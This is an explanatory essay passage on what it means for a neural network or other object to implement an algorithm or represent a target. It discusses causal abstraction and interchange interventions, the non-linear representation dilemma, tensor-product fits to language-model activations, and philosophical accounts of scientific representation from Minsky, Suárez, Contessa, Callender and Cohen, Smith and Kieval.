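Researchers can measure and change every activation in an artificial neural network, so they can test such mappings directly. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use a theory called *causal abstraction* to define what researchers are testing. They describe both the network and the algorithm as *causal models*, which are sets of variables, each with a mechanism that computes its value from the values of other variables. One can run a model by setting its inputs and computing the other variables from them, or intervene on it by overriding a variable's mechanism and holding that variable at a chosen value.

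Let *L* be the network, the low-level model, and *H* the algorithm, the high-level one. A mapping τ translates settings of the network's variables into settings of the algorithm's variables, and a mapping ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every permitted intervention *i*,

τ(Run(*L* with *i*)) = Run(*H* with ω(*i*)).

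Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same outcome as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm.

Their main example comes from psychology. A subject sees two pairs of things and must judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. Humans and chimpanzees can learn this, but researchers have not shown that other primates can. An obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. B1 is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 if it doesn't, B2 does the same for the second pair, and the answer is "yes" if B1 equals B2.

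A simplified version of their network consists of two copies of the toy layer from the temperature example. It receives four inputs, each 0 or 1, and has four units:

*h*1 = max(0, *x*1 − *x*2), *h*2 = max(0, *x*2 − *x*1), *h*3 = max(0, *x*3 − *x*4), *h*4 = max(0, *x*4 − *x*3).

The next stage compares *h*1 + *h*2 with *h*3 + *h*4 and answers "yes" if they are equal. The hypothesis is that *h*1 and *h*2 together carry B1, that *h*3 and *h*4 together carry B2, and that two zeros in either pair stand for a match.

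The usual test is an *interchange intervention*, a form of the patching described earlier. A researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input and records the activations. She then runs the base input again, but overwrites *h*3 and *h*4 with the values they had for the source. She makes the same swap in the algorithm, replacing the base's value of B2 with the source's. If the hypothesis is right, the network and the algorithm will give the same answer after the swap.

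| | Base | Source | Base after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 |
| B1, B2 in the algorithm | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| *h*1 to *h*4 in the network | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Answer from both | no | no | yes |

She repeats this for many pairs of inputs. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. A wrong hypothesis can fail this test. Suppose she thinks that *h*1 alone carries B1. Using the same two inputs, she swaps B1 in the algorithm from 1 to 0, which changes the answer to "yes". But *h*1 is 0 for both inputs, so overwriting it changes nothing, and the network still answers "no".

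Trained networks rarely keep their variables in separate units like this. Suppose one unit holds the sum of two quantities and another holds their difference. Neither unit holds either quantity on its own, but rotating the two units' axes by 45 degrees and rescaling recovers both. An earlier team led by Geiger trained a network on the two-pairs task and could not find B1 and B2 in any sets of units, but found them after a rotation. Researchers now search for such rotations automatically. They convert a layer's activations into new coordinates, swap some of the coordinates, convert the result back, and adjust the conversion until the network's answers after each swap match the algorithm's. The conversion, or *alignment map*, must be reversible so that no information is lost.

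Geiger and colleagues hold that a system implements an algorithm *only if* the algorithm is an abstraction of the system under some reversible translation. They put no limit on how complicated the translation may be, and give a small circuit as an example. One of its units computes whether the first pair matches, another computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies that answer. No unit is devoted to the second pair. But the answer and whether the first pair matches together determine whether the second pair matches, so a reversible translation turns this circuit into the original algorithm. Changing B1 in the translated circuit requires replacing the mechanisms of two units, not just overwriting one value.

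### The non-linear representation dilemma

The freedom to choose any translation turns out to bring back the triviality argument. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under five assumptions every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task. They assume that:

- the possible inputs are *countable*, meaning that one could put them in a numbered list, as one can with all finite strings of text;
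- every layer is *injective*, so that different inputs always produce different activations;
- in every layer, each possible output has at least one pattern of activations that would produce it;
- the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the order of steps in the algorithm;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because a sufficiently complicated alignment map can act as a lookup table. Each input produces its own pattern of activations, so the map can label that pattern with the intermediate values the algorithm would have for that input. A swap may create a combination of labels that no input produces. The map can convert that combination into an unused pattern from which the rest of the network happens to give the required answer. The network, like the notebook, only has to keep its inputs distinct.

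The theorem is weaker than Putnam's conclusion in one way, because it requires the network and the algorithm to give the same outputs, so a network that adds numbers does not count as playing chess. Its assumptions can also fail. The four-unit network above violates injectivity, since its first two units are both 0 whether the first pair is 1, 1 or 0, 0. No map could therefore match it to an algorithm that remembers the first input. For transformers, the type of network behind most language models, Sutter and colleagues show that injectivity almost surely holds before training if rounding is ignored. They acknowledge that the assumption about outputs may fail in theory, though in practice language models seem able to produce every output in their vocabulary.

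An existence proof does not show that anyone could find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained a small three-layer network on the two-pairs task, where it gave the right answer more than 99 percent of the time. With a linear map, the interchange intervention accuracy for B1 and B2 fell sharply in the third layer, as in earlier work. With a non-linear map (itself a reversible neural network of up to ten layers), it was close to perfect in all three layers. With the most complex map, accuracy exceeded 80 percent before training, when the network's weights were still random. For an algorithm that copies the first input and then computes the answer in one step, accuracy stayed near 50 percent with every map, about what guessing would give. They attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps, because the first input did seem to be present in the activations.

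The results for language models were more striking. The task was to complete sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, who must be Juana. The proposed algorithm's one intermediate variable records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested four Pythia models, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task. Yet the non-linear maps reached 100 percent accuracy on all four before training, when the models' weights were random. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect on it at every stage of training, while the accuracy of a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's performance.

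A model with random weights cannot be running an algorithm for tracking names. But its activations differ from sentence to sentence, and a map with enough layers can learn to compute the answer from those differences. Perfect interchange accuracy with such a map is therefore no evidence about the model. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because researchers may miss variables that a network uses but encodes nonlinearly if they allow only linear maps, and will find whatever they look for if they allow any map.

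The dilemma also affects claims about content. On Geiger and colleagues' account, B2 means something like "those two faces have the same expression" because of its role in the algorithm. If every algorithm for the task fits the network, then every assignment of meanings that goes with one of those algorithms fits it too.

### Restricting the mapping

Geiger and colleagues accept that the theorem is a triviality argument, and a stronger one than Putnam's or Searle's. They had offered abstraction only as a necessary condition, so they can add others. They also compare the theorem with results, usually seen as good news, showing that any agent that performs well enough must have some internal structure corresponding to its task. On this reading, the proof shows how to control a successful network in terms of any algorithm. That makes the theorem less alarming, but it doesn't help a researcher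 who wants to know which of two algorithms a network runs. For such questions, Geiger and colleagues recommend looking at generalisation and prediction.

Most research on networks restricts the mapping to linear functions, often without saying so. A plausible justification is that each layer begins by computing weighted sums, so the next layer could easily use a variable that a weighted sum can extract. The restriction also fits the Pythia results, in which linear maps, unlike complex ones, did not make untrained models appear to implement the algorithm. But networks can also store information non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks, trained by Csordás and others to repeat sequences, in which the direction of a vector encodes a symbol and its length encodes the symbol's position. A linear map cannot separate the two. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no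 such case in a large pretrained language model, though this may be because researchers mostly search with linear tools. Linear maps can also be misleading. Sutter and colleagues sometimes found that even a linear map gave higher accuracy than the network itself, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task.

Another option is to prefer simple mappings. In a digital circuit, a single rule such as "low voltages count as 0 and high voltages as 1" covers every moment of every run. The mapping for the rock needs a new entry for each step, and whoever writes the entries must already know what the automaton does. Simplicity explains well why the rock doesn't count, but it is less useful for closer cases, because nobody has a principled way to decide how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. Researchers who use probes have argued about the same trade-off for years without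 settling it.

A mapping can also be required to work on cases that were not used to build it. Putnam's mapping covers only the four states he started with, and Newman's list of pairs doesn't determine where a fourth object would come in the order, so neither can meet this requirement. Sutter and colleagues ran such a test on the mango sentences, and accuracy was low when none of the names in the test sentences had been used to fit the map. This requirement looks like the most promising restriction because it depends on an experiment rather than a prior opinion about how networks store things. But the new cases must differ enough from the old ones, since the maps that succeeded on untrained models had also passed a test on new sentences with familiar names.

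### Symbolic equations for a network's vectors

In an August 2026 preprint, *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues reported that trained networks have a symbolic form under a mapping that is both simple and able to generalise. When they replaced the vectors that networks compute with vectors from an explicit formula, the networks behaved almost as before.

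The formula has to capture order as well as content. If one represents a sentence by adding up a vector for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same sum. *Tensor product representations*, which Paul Smolensky introduced in 1987, avoid this by pairing each element, or *filler*, with a *role* such as subject or object. Suppose that cats is the vector (1, 0) and dogs is (0, 1), and that subject is (1, 0) and object is (0, 1). The tensor product of a filler and a role is the table of all products of their entries. Leaving out the verb, which is the same in both sentences, the two sums of tables are

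cats as subject + dogs as object = [1 0; 0 1],

dogs as subject + cats as object = [0 1; 1 0],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The tables differ, and one can read off which animal has which role. The full formula for a representation is

*E* = *W*(Σ *fᵢ* ⊗ *rᵢ*) + *b*,

where *fᵢ* and *rᵢ* are the vectors for each filler and its role, and *W* and *b* stretch, rotate and shift the result. Someone looking at the numbers in *E* might see no pattern in them at all.

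McCoy and colleagues fit this formula to a network with a method called DISCOVER. They choose the fillers and roles, then adjust the vectors, *W* and *b* until *E* is as close as possible to the network's own activations. They then replace those activations with *E*, run the rest of the network, and count how often it still gives the right answer. Sutter and colleagues had trained their maps to make the network answer correctly after a swap. DISCOVER is fitted only to match the activations, so correct answers are independent evidence that it has captured something the network uses.

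The simplest experiments used lists of one to six letters, which networks learned to copy, reverse or interleave (taking letters alternately from the start and the end). McCoy and colleagues trained ten networks of each of four types for every task. The best roles gave each letter's position from both ends of the list. With these roles, average accuracy was above 99 percent for eleven of the twelve combinations of network type and task, and 97.3 percent for the other. Assigning every letter the same role failed on all three tasks, as expected, but worked well for networks that learned to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant. Roles based on each letter's neighbours did worse than positions even though there were 729 of them instead of 21, so the successes were not simply due to having more numbers to adjust.

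They then tested the formula on GPT-OSS-20b, an open language model from OpenAI, using six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and three ways of rewriting English sentences. At every layer, they replaced the model's vectors for the varying part of the input with vectors computed from the formula. With roles designed for each task, such as "adjective modifying the object", the model did nearly as well as it had with its own vectors. The largest drop was 2.36 percent, in arithmetic.

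The formula also predicts what an edit should do. Changing a filler means subtracting the vector for the old pair and adding the vector for the new one. Given −2 + 3 × −4, the model outputs −14. After an edit that replaced 3 with 8, it should output −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8 percent of the time. McCoy and colleagues also edited roles. They took a sentence in which economists stopped some polite tourists and moved "polite" from the object to the subject, without changing the input text. The model then rewrote the sentence as if the economists, not the tourists, were polite. Such edits succeeded 98 percent of the time for adjectives and 89.2 percent for prepositional phrases. The average over 31 types of edit was 90.3 percent.

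In their test most relevant to triviality, they withheld certain pairs while fitting the formula. For instance, DISCOVER might be fitted on lists with the letter C in many positions but never third, and then have to predict the vector for a list with C third. If the network stored each pair as an arbitrary unit, DISCOVER could only match the *n* unfamiliar letters to the *n* remaining places at random, and would be right with probability 1/*n*!. It did much better than that for nearly all the networks, except one type of network on interleaving and GPT-OSS on arithmetic. DISCOVER failed on networks that McCoy and colleagues had built by hand to lack systematic pairing, which shows that the method does not find this form everywhere.

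The result has limits, most of which McCoy and colleagues discuss. The inputs followed fixed templates, and they studied only one large model on the full set of tasks, which took more than 3,000 hours on powerful chips. They didn't investigate how a network produces such vectors. Several rival schemes for encoding symbols are special cases of the same formula, so a good fit doesn't show which one a network uses. The fitted formula may also include more structure than the network has. For example, roles that give a symbol's position from both ends would fit a network that encodes only its position from the left.

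McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks approximate symbol systems without quite being symbol systems, a view that Smolensky calls *limitivism*. As part of their evidence, they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct a complex sentence from the vector that GPT-OSS computes for the sentence's full stop. The decoder got every word right 71 percent of the time with the model's own vectors, but 96 percent of the time with vectors from DISCOVER's formula, even though it had never trained on those. They take this to mean that the formula is a clean version of a structure that the model realises imperfectly. They may be right, but DISCOVER computes its vectors from the sentence itself, so it could be supplying details that the model's vector had blurred or lost. Either way, having a form in this sense is a matter of degree, whereas the types in Haugeland's digital systems can be read and written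 perfectly.

### The alien computer

DISCOVER needs a person to propose the fillers and roles, and McCoy and colleagues chose tasks for which they could make good guesses. The problem is harder when nobody has thought of the system's form yet. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *koan divining alien datastructures from ram activations* (2024), published on an AI alignment research forum, is a dialogue about this problem. Explorers find a working computer in the ruins of an alien civilisation. They can see its memory, arrays of capacitors that charge and discharge in complex patterns, but they don't know what any of the patterns mean. How could they discover what the computer is doing?

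Two speakers, Red and Blue, begin with a more familiar version. The computer is secretly running a program that uses a *hash table*, which stores items so that they can be found quickly. The program applies a scrambling function to each item's name to determine which numbered slot the item goes in. To find the item later, the program scrambles the name again and goes straight to that slot. Sometimes two names lead to the same slot, which programmers call a collision. An investigator who has never heard of hash tables, or anything like them, may look at the memory but may not read the code or use the screen or keyboard.

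Blue suggests looking for correlations in the memory and inferring causes from them. Red thinks this would be very slow. The table occupies a different region of memory each time the program runs, different data produce different collisions, and some programming languages change the scrambling function at random between runs. Michael Faraday could handle magnets and currents directly when he studied electricity and magnetism, but the investigator sees only a garbled picture of the hash table in memory. An expert might still recognise a hash table from the pattern of collisions, or from the moments when the program moves everything into a larger table, but the investigator has no such pattern in mind.

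Red then asks what advice would help an investigator called Green, short of explaining the answer. Blue proposes running simulations, consulting other people, practising on easier problems and taking performance-enhancing drugs. As a hint, Red says that nobody will ever decipher the alien machine, but that by the year 3000 humans will have a name for its mystery data structure, "J-trees". Blue eventually sees that this could be true because people will have invented J-trees on their own, since they are useful to anyone who does difficult things with computers. Green should therefore stop staring at the memory and program a computer to do something demanding, such as running a large business or a scientific project. Green would then probably need a hash table and invent one. Blue notices that this advice could fail if Green let an automated search find a working program and never learned how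 it worked.

The advice depends on medium independence. Humans can learn the form of J-trees from their own machines because the form isn't specific to the aliens' capacitors. In Benson-Tilsen's terms, the physical boundary around a system is not a boundary to understanding it. Someone who learns addition elsewhere, for example, comes to understand much of what happens inside a calculator. A record of the memory and processor of the aliens' computer might in some sense be complete and still be a poor place to look for the idea. Red says the same about neuroscience and minds, and draws a parallel with efforts to understand AI systems from their activations.

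Inventing J-trees would not show that the alien machine uses them. Someone would still have to map J-trees onto the capacitors, and with a sufficiently complicated mapping, one could find J-trees in any busy memory. The dialogue assumes that the object is a computer and that there is a fact about which data structure it uses. Putnam and Searle would ask what makes either assumption true. A defender could answer with the tests that McCoy and colleagues used. A good mapping should be short, cover data that nobody had seen when it was devised, and predict what happens when someone changes the charge on a few capacitors.

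Benson-Tilsen also separates understanding from prediction. If a neural network learned to predict each state of the memory from the one before it, its owner could forecast every capacitor's state and still not know what a hash table is. Red suggests better signs of understanding. A person who understands hash tables can build one without the recordings, recognise a different one in another machine, adapt the idea for a new purpose, or explain it in a few paragraphs. She could do all of this without being able to recover any item the aliens had stored.

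## The liberal criterion: a representation lets one answer questions about its target

On the liberal criterion, a vehicle represents a target if it lets someone draw interesting and mostly true conclusions about that target. By this standard, Fry's hourly averages represent the air temperature even though nobody can recover his separate readings from them.

### Minsky's observer

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky gave an early version of the criterion in *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965). He wrote that an object A* is a model of another object A, for an observer B, to the extent that B can use A* to answer the questions about A that interest B. If A is part of the world, B can question it by doing experiments. A* is a good model if the answers B gets from it agree, on the whole, with the results those experiments would have.

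Shipbuilders use a model in this way when they tow a small hull through a tank to find out how much resistance a liner will meet at sea. Suppose the liner will travel at 20 knots and the model is one twenty-fifth of its length. To get the same pattern of waves, they divide the speed by the square root of 25 and tow the model at 4 knots. They then convert the measured force into a force on the liner. The part due to waves grows with the cube of the length, so they multiply it by 25 cubed, or 15,625. Friction follows a different rule, so they calculate it separately.

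In symbols, B encodes a question *q* as *e*(*q*), puts it to the model, and decodes the result with *d*. If A(*q*) is the answer that an experiment would give, the model is good to the extent that

*d*(A*(*e*(*q*))) = A(*q*)

for the questions that matter to B.

Minsky insisted that the relation has three terms, and that leaving out the observer B leads to circular definitions or to vague talk of "essential features". The model ship has the liner's shape but not its weight, engines or colour. Shape counts as an essential feature here only because the builder wants to know about resistance. A company choosing paint for the liner would need a different model, which might not have to float.

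The towing tank also illustrates Minsky's worry that much of the knowledge is in the encoding and decoding, not in the model itself. The wooden hull does not contain the rule about cubes or the theory of friction, and a builder who just multiplied the force by 25 would get a useless answer. Minsky saw the same difficulty in minds. When a man answers questions about the world, we credit him with an internal model, which Minsky calls W*. Minsky did not expect to find a division between a W* that holds all the man's knowledge and general-purpose machinery that codes questions and decodes answers, because people use some of their knowledge to encode and interpret. He kept the idea of a model anyway, as an intuitive notion whose boundaries are hard to draw.

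### Inference, structure and stipulation

Philosophers of science call this *surrogative reasoning*, Chris Swoyer's 1991 term for using one thing to learn about another. Gabriele Contessa, in *Representation, Interpretation, and Surrogative Reasoning* (2007), illustrates it with the London Underground. The logo and the map both stand for the network, but only the map helps a passenger get from Holborn to Finsbury Park. Swoyer attributed such successes to a structure that the representation and its target share. For instance, the stations on a line come in the same order on the map as in the network.

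Mauricio Suárez, in *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation* (2004), does not require a representation to share a structure with its target. He gives two conditions that A must meet to represent B in science. First, A's *representational force* must point to B, meaning that the way people use A leads a competent and informed person to think of B. A spiral staircase can represent a spring or a molecule of DNA, depending on its use. Second, A must allow such a person to draw specific inferences about B that an arbitrary sign would not have supported equally well. For example, if two pens stand for ships and the paper under them for the sea, one can infer that the ships' paths may cross and that the ships may collide, but one can't infer this if the paper stands for the ships and the pens for the sea.

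Suárez regards these conditions as necessary but not sufficient, and does not think there is a deeper relation to find. Other philosophers had explained successful inference by saying that the model represents its target. *Denotation Inference and Scientific Representation* says that inferentialists like Suárez "invert" that order and explain representation by inference. Contessa objects that this makes our ability to learn from models look mysterious. On his account, the user interprets the vehicle in terms of the target, and this interpretation both makes the vehicle a representation and explains why she can reason with it.

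Neither philosopher requires the conclusions to be true. Suárez imagines a photograph of himself waving a Union Jack at a royal parade. A competent viewer might infer that he is British, which is false, but the viewer has not misread the photograph. Contessa borrows the logicians' distinction between *valid* and *sound* inferences. A 1930s Underground map shows no direct train between Euston and Oxford Circus. Someone who uses it to conclude that there is no direct train today has made a valid inference, but not a sound one, because the Victoria line now connects the two stations. For Contessa, a representation is completely faithful if all the valid inferences from it are sound, and partially faithful if some are.

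Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen (2006), in *There Is No Special Problem About Scientific Representation*, think that even Suárez's conditions are too strict. In their view, a salt shaker represents Madagascar if somebody at dinner stipulates that it does. The stipulation works because the speaker's thoughts already represent Madagascar. The hard problem is therefore how thoughts represent anything, which philosophers of mind have to solve anyway. Drawings, models and equations represent in the same way as the salt shaker and differ only in being more useful. An upturned right hand is convenient for representing Michigan because it has roughly the same shape. A left hand would be a foolish choice, but it could still represent Michigan.

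The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) raises the obvious objection that nobody can learn about Madagascar from a salt shaker. If the shaker stood to the right of the pepper mill, as Madagascar lies east of Mozambique, we could learn something, but from the arrangement of the table rather than from the stipulation. Callender and Cohen would agree that the shaker teaches us nothing, but they deny that this stops it from being a representation.

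The neuroscientist Yohan John, in *"Representation" means exactly what you think it means*, starts from everyday uses of the word, which he sums up as "X is a representation of Y to Z". He notes that a painting is not a representation of anything to a baffled museum-goer. The formula suggests a behavioural test in which someone is given the vehicle, with the target hidden, and asked for true claims about the target. She could make hundreds using the Underground map, but the salt shaker would add nothing to what she already knew about Madagascar.

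These accounts agree about ordinary maps. They come apart over a vehicle with a target but no information, a vehicle whose information is all wrong, and a natural sign that nobody has learned to read. (On the last, Callender and Cohen use Paul Grice's theory as an illustration. Grice held that some signs, such as smoke or the rings of a tree, represent independently of what anyone thinks.)

| | Salt shaker named "Madagascar" | Map on which every connection is wrong | Tree rings before anyone knew what they showed |
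|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky | no, as it answers no questions | at best a very bad model | no, as nobody could use them yet |
| Suárez | not in the scientific sense | yes, an inaccurate one | no, as no use pointed to the tree's age |
| Contessa | no, it only denotes the island | yes, a completely unfaithful one | no, as nobody interpreted them |
| Callender and Cohen | yes | yes, if someone stipulates it | yes, on Grice's theory |
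| The behavioural test | fails | fails | fails until someone can read them |

The wrong map is the most important case. If a representation must yield mostly true conclusions, a sufficiently bad map is not a representation at all. That is odd, because a tourist can follow such a map and get lost. Suárez and Contessa can say that the map represents the network inaccurately, because they separate what the map is about from how well it describes its target. A test that counts true answers does not separate the two.

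### What the criterion covers

Despite this difficulty, the criterion covers many different cases. The equation for an ideal pendulum looks nothing like a tyre swing, but it gives a period of about 3.2 seconds for a 2.5-metre rope, which you can check with a watch. A caricature can get a politician's nose wrong by several centimetres, and people still recognise him from it at once. Suárez says that a viewer who knows the history can learn about Pope Innocent X's character, and even about the Church as an institution, from Velázquez's portrait.

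Theories based on likeness have trouble with such a range, and also with direction. The Forth Bridge is as similar to a drawing of it as the drawing is to the bridge, yet the bridge does not represent the drawing. Everything is also similar to itself, but most things do not represent themselves. Suárez still treats likeness as one of several means by which a vehicle can support inferences.

The criterion also allows for degrees. The pendulum equation predicts the period of small swings well but not when the swing will stop, because it leaves out friction and so implies that the swing never will. A liberal can say this without deciding whether the equation is a true picture of the swing. A representation also doesn't have to be complete. Lewis Carroll and Jorge Luis Borges both wrote about mapmakers who produced a map as large as the country, only for people to abandon the map. Passengers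 find the Underground map easier to use because it leaves out the insides of the stations.

### Too many representations

Critics reply that this criterion is so generous that almost everything counts as a representation. At Baker and colleagues' first level, a racing heart represents excitement because the two reliably go together. A liberal has to accept this example too, since a nurse watching a monitor can infer that a patient may be excited. By the same criterion, causes represent their effects, since a lit match in dry grass is as good a guide to a coming fire as smoke is to a present one. Somebody who knows how warm the air was at three o'clock can also work out what is on Fry's tape, which seems to make the air a representation of the tape. Callender and Cohen argue against all theories of this kind that some inference connects any two things, so the theories are empty unless they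 specify which inferences count. They think attempts to specify this have been too narrow to cover the variety of science.

Liberals can accept the heart and the match. A nurse can learn something from a racing heart, but not much, because exercise, fear and coffee can all cause one. She would learn more by asking the patient. The backwards case, in which the weather represents the tape, is also less absurd than it sounds. An archivist who had lost the tape but kept an independent record of the weather might well use that record to fill in the missing digits. Those who still find the case absurd can exclude it by adopting Suárez's first condition, since people use tapes to find out about the air and hardly ever the reverse.

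The criterion is also stricter than a theory on which carrying information is enough, because it requires someone who can use the information. John mentions the undeciphered symbols of the Indus Valley civilisation, which some researchers believe are writing. If they are right, the symbols may carry a lot of information about trade or religion, but nobody can currently use them to answer a question about either.

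John nonetheless defends a loose use of the word. Suppose that a group of neurons becomes active whenever an animal has to remember something, and that damage to them makes the animal forget. Experimenters need a verb for what the neurons do with the information long before they can explain how the neurons do it, and he wonders what verb would be better than "represent". "Carry information about" describes the correlation but not the effect of the damage. The loose use is harmless as long as nobody treats it as an explanation. If "a match represents a fire" means only that one could predict the fire from the match, it adds nothing to knowing that matches start fires.

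### Interesting to whom?

Which questions are interesting depends on who is asking. The Underground map is an excellent representation for a passenger but nearly useless to an engineer who needs to know how deep the tunnels are. Similarly, two researchers with different questions in mind could examine the same activations, disagree about whether they represent the target, and both be right. This looks like a serious defect in the criterion if what a network represents is supposed to be a fact about the network, like its number of layers.

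Minsky meant the definition to depend on the observer and her questions. Once we fix both, whether the answers agree with experiment is an objective matter, just as the length of a journey is a fact even though it depends on where one starts. Because of this dependence, "this layer represents temperature" is shorthand for a longer claim, which should mention an observer and a range of questions.

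One can also abuse this freedom by choosing questions so easy that any vehicle will do. Someone who looks at the salt shaker and answers "yes" whenever asked whether Madagascar is an island will always be right. Suárez's requirement that the inferences be specific excludes this case, because a pepper mill would have served equally well.

### The reader's contribution

A retired train driver who has memorised the whole Underground could look at a blank card and answer every question about the network correctly. Nobody would call the card a representation of the network, even though he "used" it when answering. It seems that anything can meet the liberal criterion if its reader has memorised enough answers.

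The remedy is to change the vehicle and see whether the answers change. In 1775 Paul Revere and his friends agreed on a signal from a church tower in Boston, one lantern if British troops were coming by land and two if by sea. Revere could infer from two lanterns which way the soldiers would come and, since he knew the area, perhaps which towns they would reach first. He already had most of the knowledge behind these conclusions, but one lantern would have led him to different ones. The signal gave him one bit of information because it distinguished two possibilities. The driver's blank card gives him none, because he would have given the same answers without it.

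This test helps less when the vehicle does vary but the reader has to do a lot of work to interpret it. With their most complex maps, Sutter and colleagues found a name-tracking variable even in language models with random weights. The activations varied with the sentence, so they contributed something, but the knowledge of which variations mattered came from training the map. Similarly, a reader can recover all of an encrypted weather record with the key but almost nothing without it, although the marks are the same.

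Minsky's scepticism about boundaries seems right here. We can say what a particular reader can do with and without a vehicle, but there may be no fact about whether the reader or the vehicle contains the knowledge. In practice, we can specify the reader in advance. "The tape represents the temperature to anyone who knows the weather code" is a precise claim, and it would be false of a blank tape however clever the reader was.

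### Whose content?

A vehicle usually supports conclusions about many things. A tree's rings show its age, and their widths may show which years were dry. Fry's voltage gives information about the thermocouple's junction, the air around it and the time of day. Each of these is a possible target under the criterion, which gives no way to choose between them.

When a vehicle has human readers, they decide what to ask about and agree on a code that gives each mark its content. Nobody who knows the weather code thinks that 10214 is a report about the time of day, even if one could guess the time from it. Philosophers call this *derived intentionality*, meaning that the marks are about something only because people's thoughts are. *Locating representations in the brain* points out that this can't explain how a brain comes to have content of its own, since the thoughts are what we wanted to explain.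 The idea that a state means "snake" if snakes and only snakes cause it has trouble with mistakes, because a twig that someone mistakes for a snake causes the same state.

The liberal criterion does no better with the twig. A researcher who records the state can use it to answer "Is there a snake?", and she will usually be right. She will be right more often if she asks "Is there a snake or something that looks like one?" So if we prefer true conclusions, we will choose the content on which the animal made no mistake. I expect a liberal can only concede that the criterion identifies what someone could learn from a state, not what the state means to the animal.

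### Super-sunflowers

Brian Cantwell Smith thinks a representation must also be partly separate from its target. drossbucket's *The middle distance* collects three examples from his book *On the Origin of Objects*. In the first, ordinary sunflowers turn to follow the sun but stop or droop when it goes behind a tree. An imaginary super-sunflower, which grows among Californian redwoods, keeps turning at about a quarter of a degree per minute while the sun is hidden. If a trunk blocks the light for forty minutes, the flower turns ten degrees and faces roughly the right way when the sun comes out.

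Smith thinks we can explain the ordinary flower without talking about representation, because light turns it much as heat bends the metal strip in a thermostat. The super-sunflower stays coordinated with something that is not currently affecting it, which he sees as a very simple forerunner of meaning.

His second example is a 32-bit word stored in a computer together with a 6-bit count of its 1s. If the word has nineteen 1s, the count is 010011, which is nineteen in binary. The count is useless if it changes at random or every time the word does. When a cosmic ray flips a bit in the word, the count has to stay the same for the error to be detectable. The third example is a file cache, a copy of some stored data that the computer can access quickly. The copy has to resemble the original, but it would be pointless if the computer had to consult the original every time.

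Smith also imagines a world made entirely of interlocking gears that never slip. An outside observer could infer the position of every gear from the position of any one of them. By the liberal criterion, each gear would be an excellent representation of all the rest. Smith thinks the gears are too tightly connected for the word "representation" to be of any interest.

A liberal can explain some of this by choosing the right questions. The ordinary sunflower helps answer "Where is the sun now?" only in good weather, while the super-sunflower also helps behind a tree, so the super-sunflower is the better representation. A count that changed with the word would be a better guide to how many 1s the word has now, but a worse guide to how many it had when someone stored it, which is what matters for finding errors.

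The gears are a harder case because the behavioural test hides the target from the person who answers but lets the target go on acting on the vehicle. Someone in a windowless room who reads the air temperature from a thermometer's cable would pass, even though the reading follows the air as rigidly as one gear follows another. I think the liberal should accept that thermometers and gears represent things to people who read them. Smith is asking how a part of the world could begin to have a target of its own without any reader, which is a different question. Even he regards his three examples as only a small step beyond the thermostat.

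### Deep networks as scientific representations

Scientists now learn about proteins and the weather from deep neural networks. On Minsky's definition, a network that forecasts tomorrow's temperatures well is a model of the weather. But the philosopher Florian Boge argued in 2022 that the internal structure of such networks is too poor in concepts to support inferences about the world. Emily Sullivan replied in 2023 that networks represent in the same way as highly idealised toy models, which also look little like their targets.

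Phillip Kieval sides with neither in his 2026 paper, *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*. He compares deep networks with simpler statistical models. In a linear model of crop yields, one number might be the change in yield for each extra degree of warmth, other things being equal. A scientist can say what that number stands for and reason from it. A deep network may have millions of weights, and nobody can normally say what feature of the crops a given weight corresponds to. Scientists who use the network don't try to. They run it and believe the output. Kieval calls this the bare form of surrogative inference, in which the scientist concludes something about the world from the model's output that P.

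Such networks do not represent if representation requires a mapping between parts of the model and features of the target, as most substantive accounts hold. The result is similar on a demanding version of inferentialism due to Khalifa, Millson and Risjord, which requires scientists to be entitled to derive the conclusion, to have interpreted the parts of the model, to have shown that the interpretation bears on their question, to have justified their measurements, and to know of nothing that defeats the inference. Kieval thinks users of deep networks can meet most of these requirements, but not the requirement to interpret the model's parts.

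Suárez's version is more accommodating. *Inference and Representation*, a review of his 2024 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reports that he still lets anything represent anything, provided that the right social practice exists and the representing object has a specific inferential capacity. A forecasting network seems to meet both conditions. Kieval accepts that this reading is possible but worries that it makes the idea trivial, because if surrogative reasoning includes reading off an output and believing it, the term no longer picks out what philosophers studying models had in mind.

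Kieval's own proposal concerns how scientists design a network. AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has parts that push its estimated distances between amino acids to obey the triangle inequality. If A is 4 units from B, and B is 5 from C, then A cannot be more than 9 from C. The designers knew that distances in proteins, like all distances in space, obey this rule, and they built it into the network. Kieval calls such choices *indirect characterisation*. They give scientists some reason to believe that the trained network has captured real structure, even though nobody can say what its activations mean. A general-purpose network applied to the same data without such choices gives them a weaker reason. In his view, indirect characterisation distinguishes a network that represents its target from one that merely predicts accurately.

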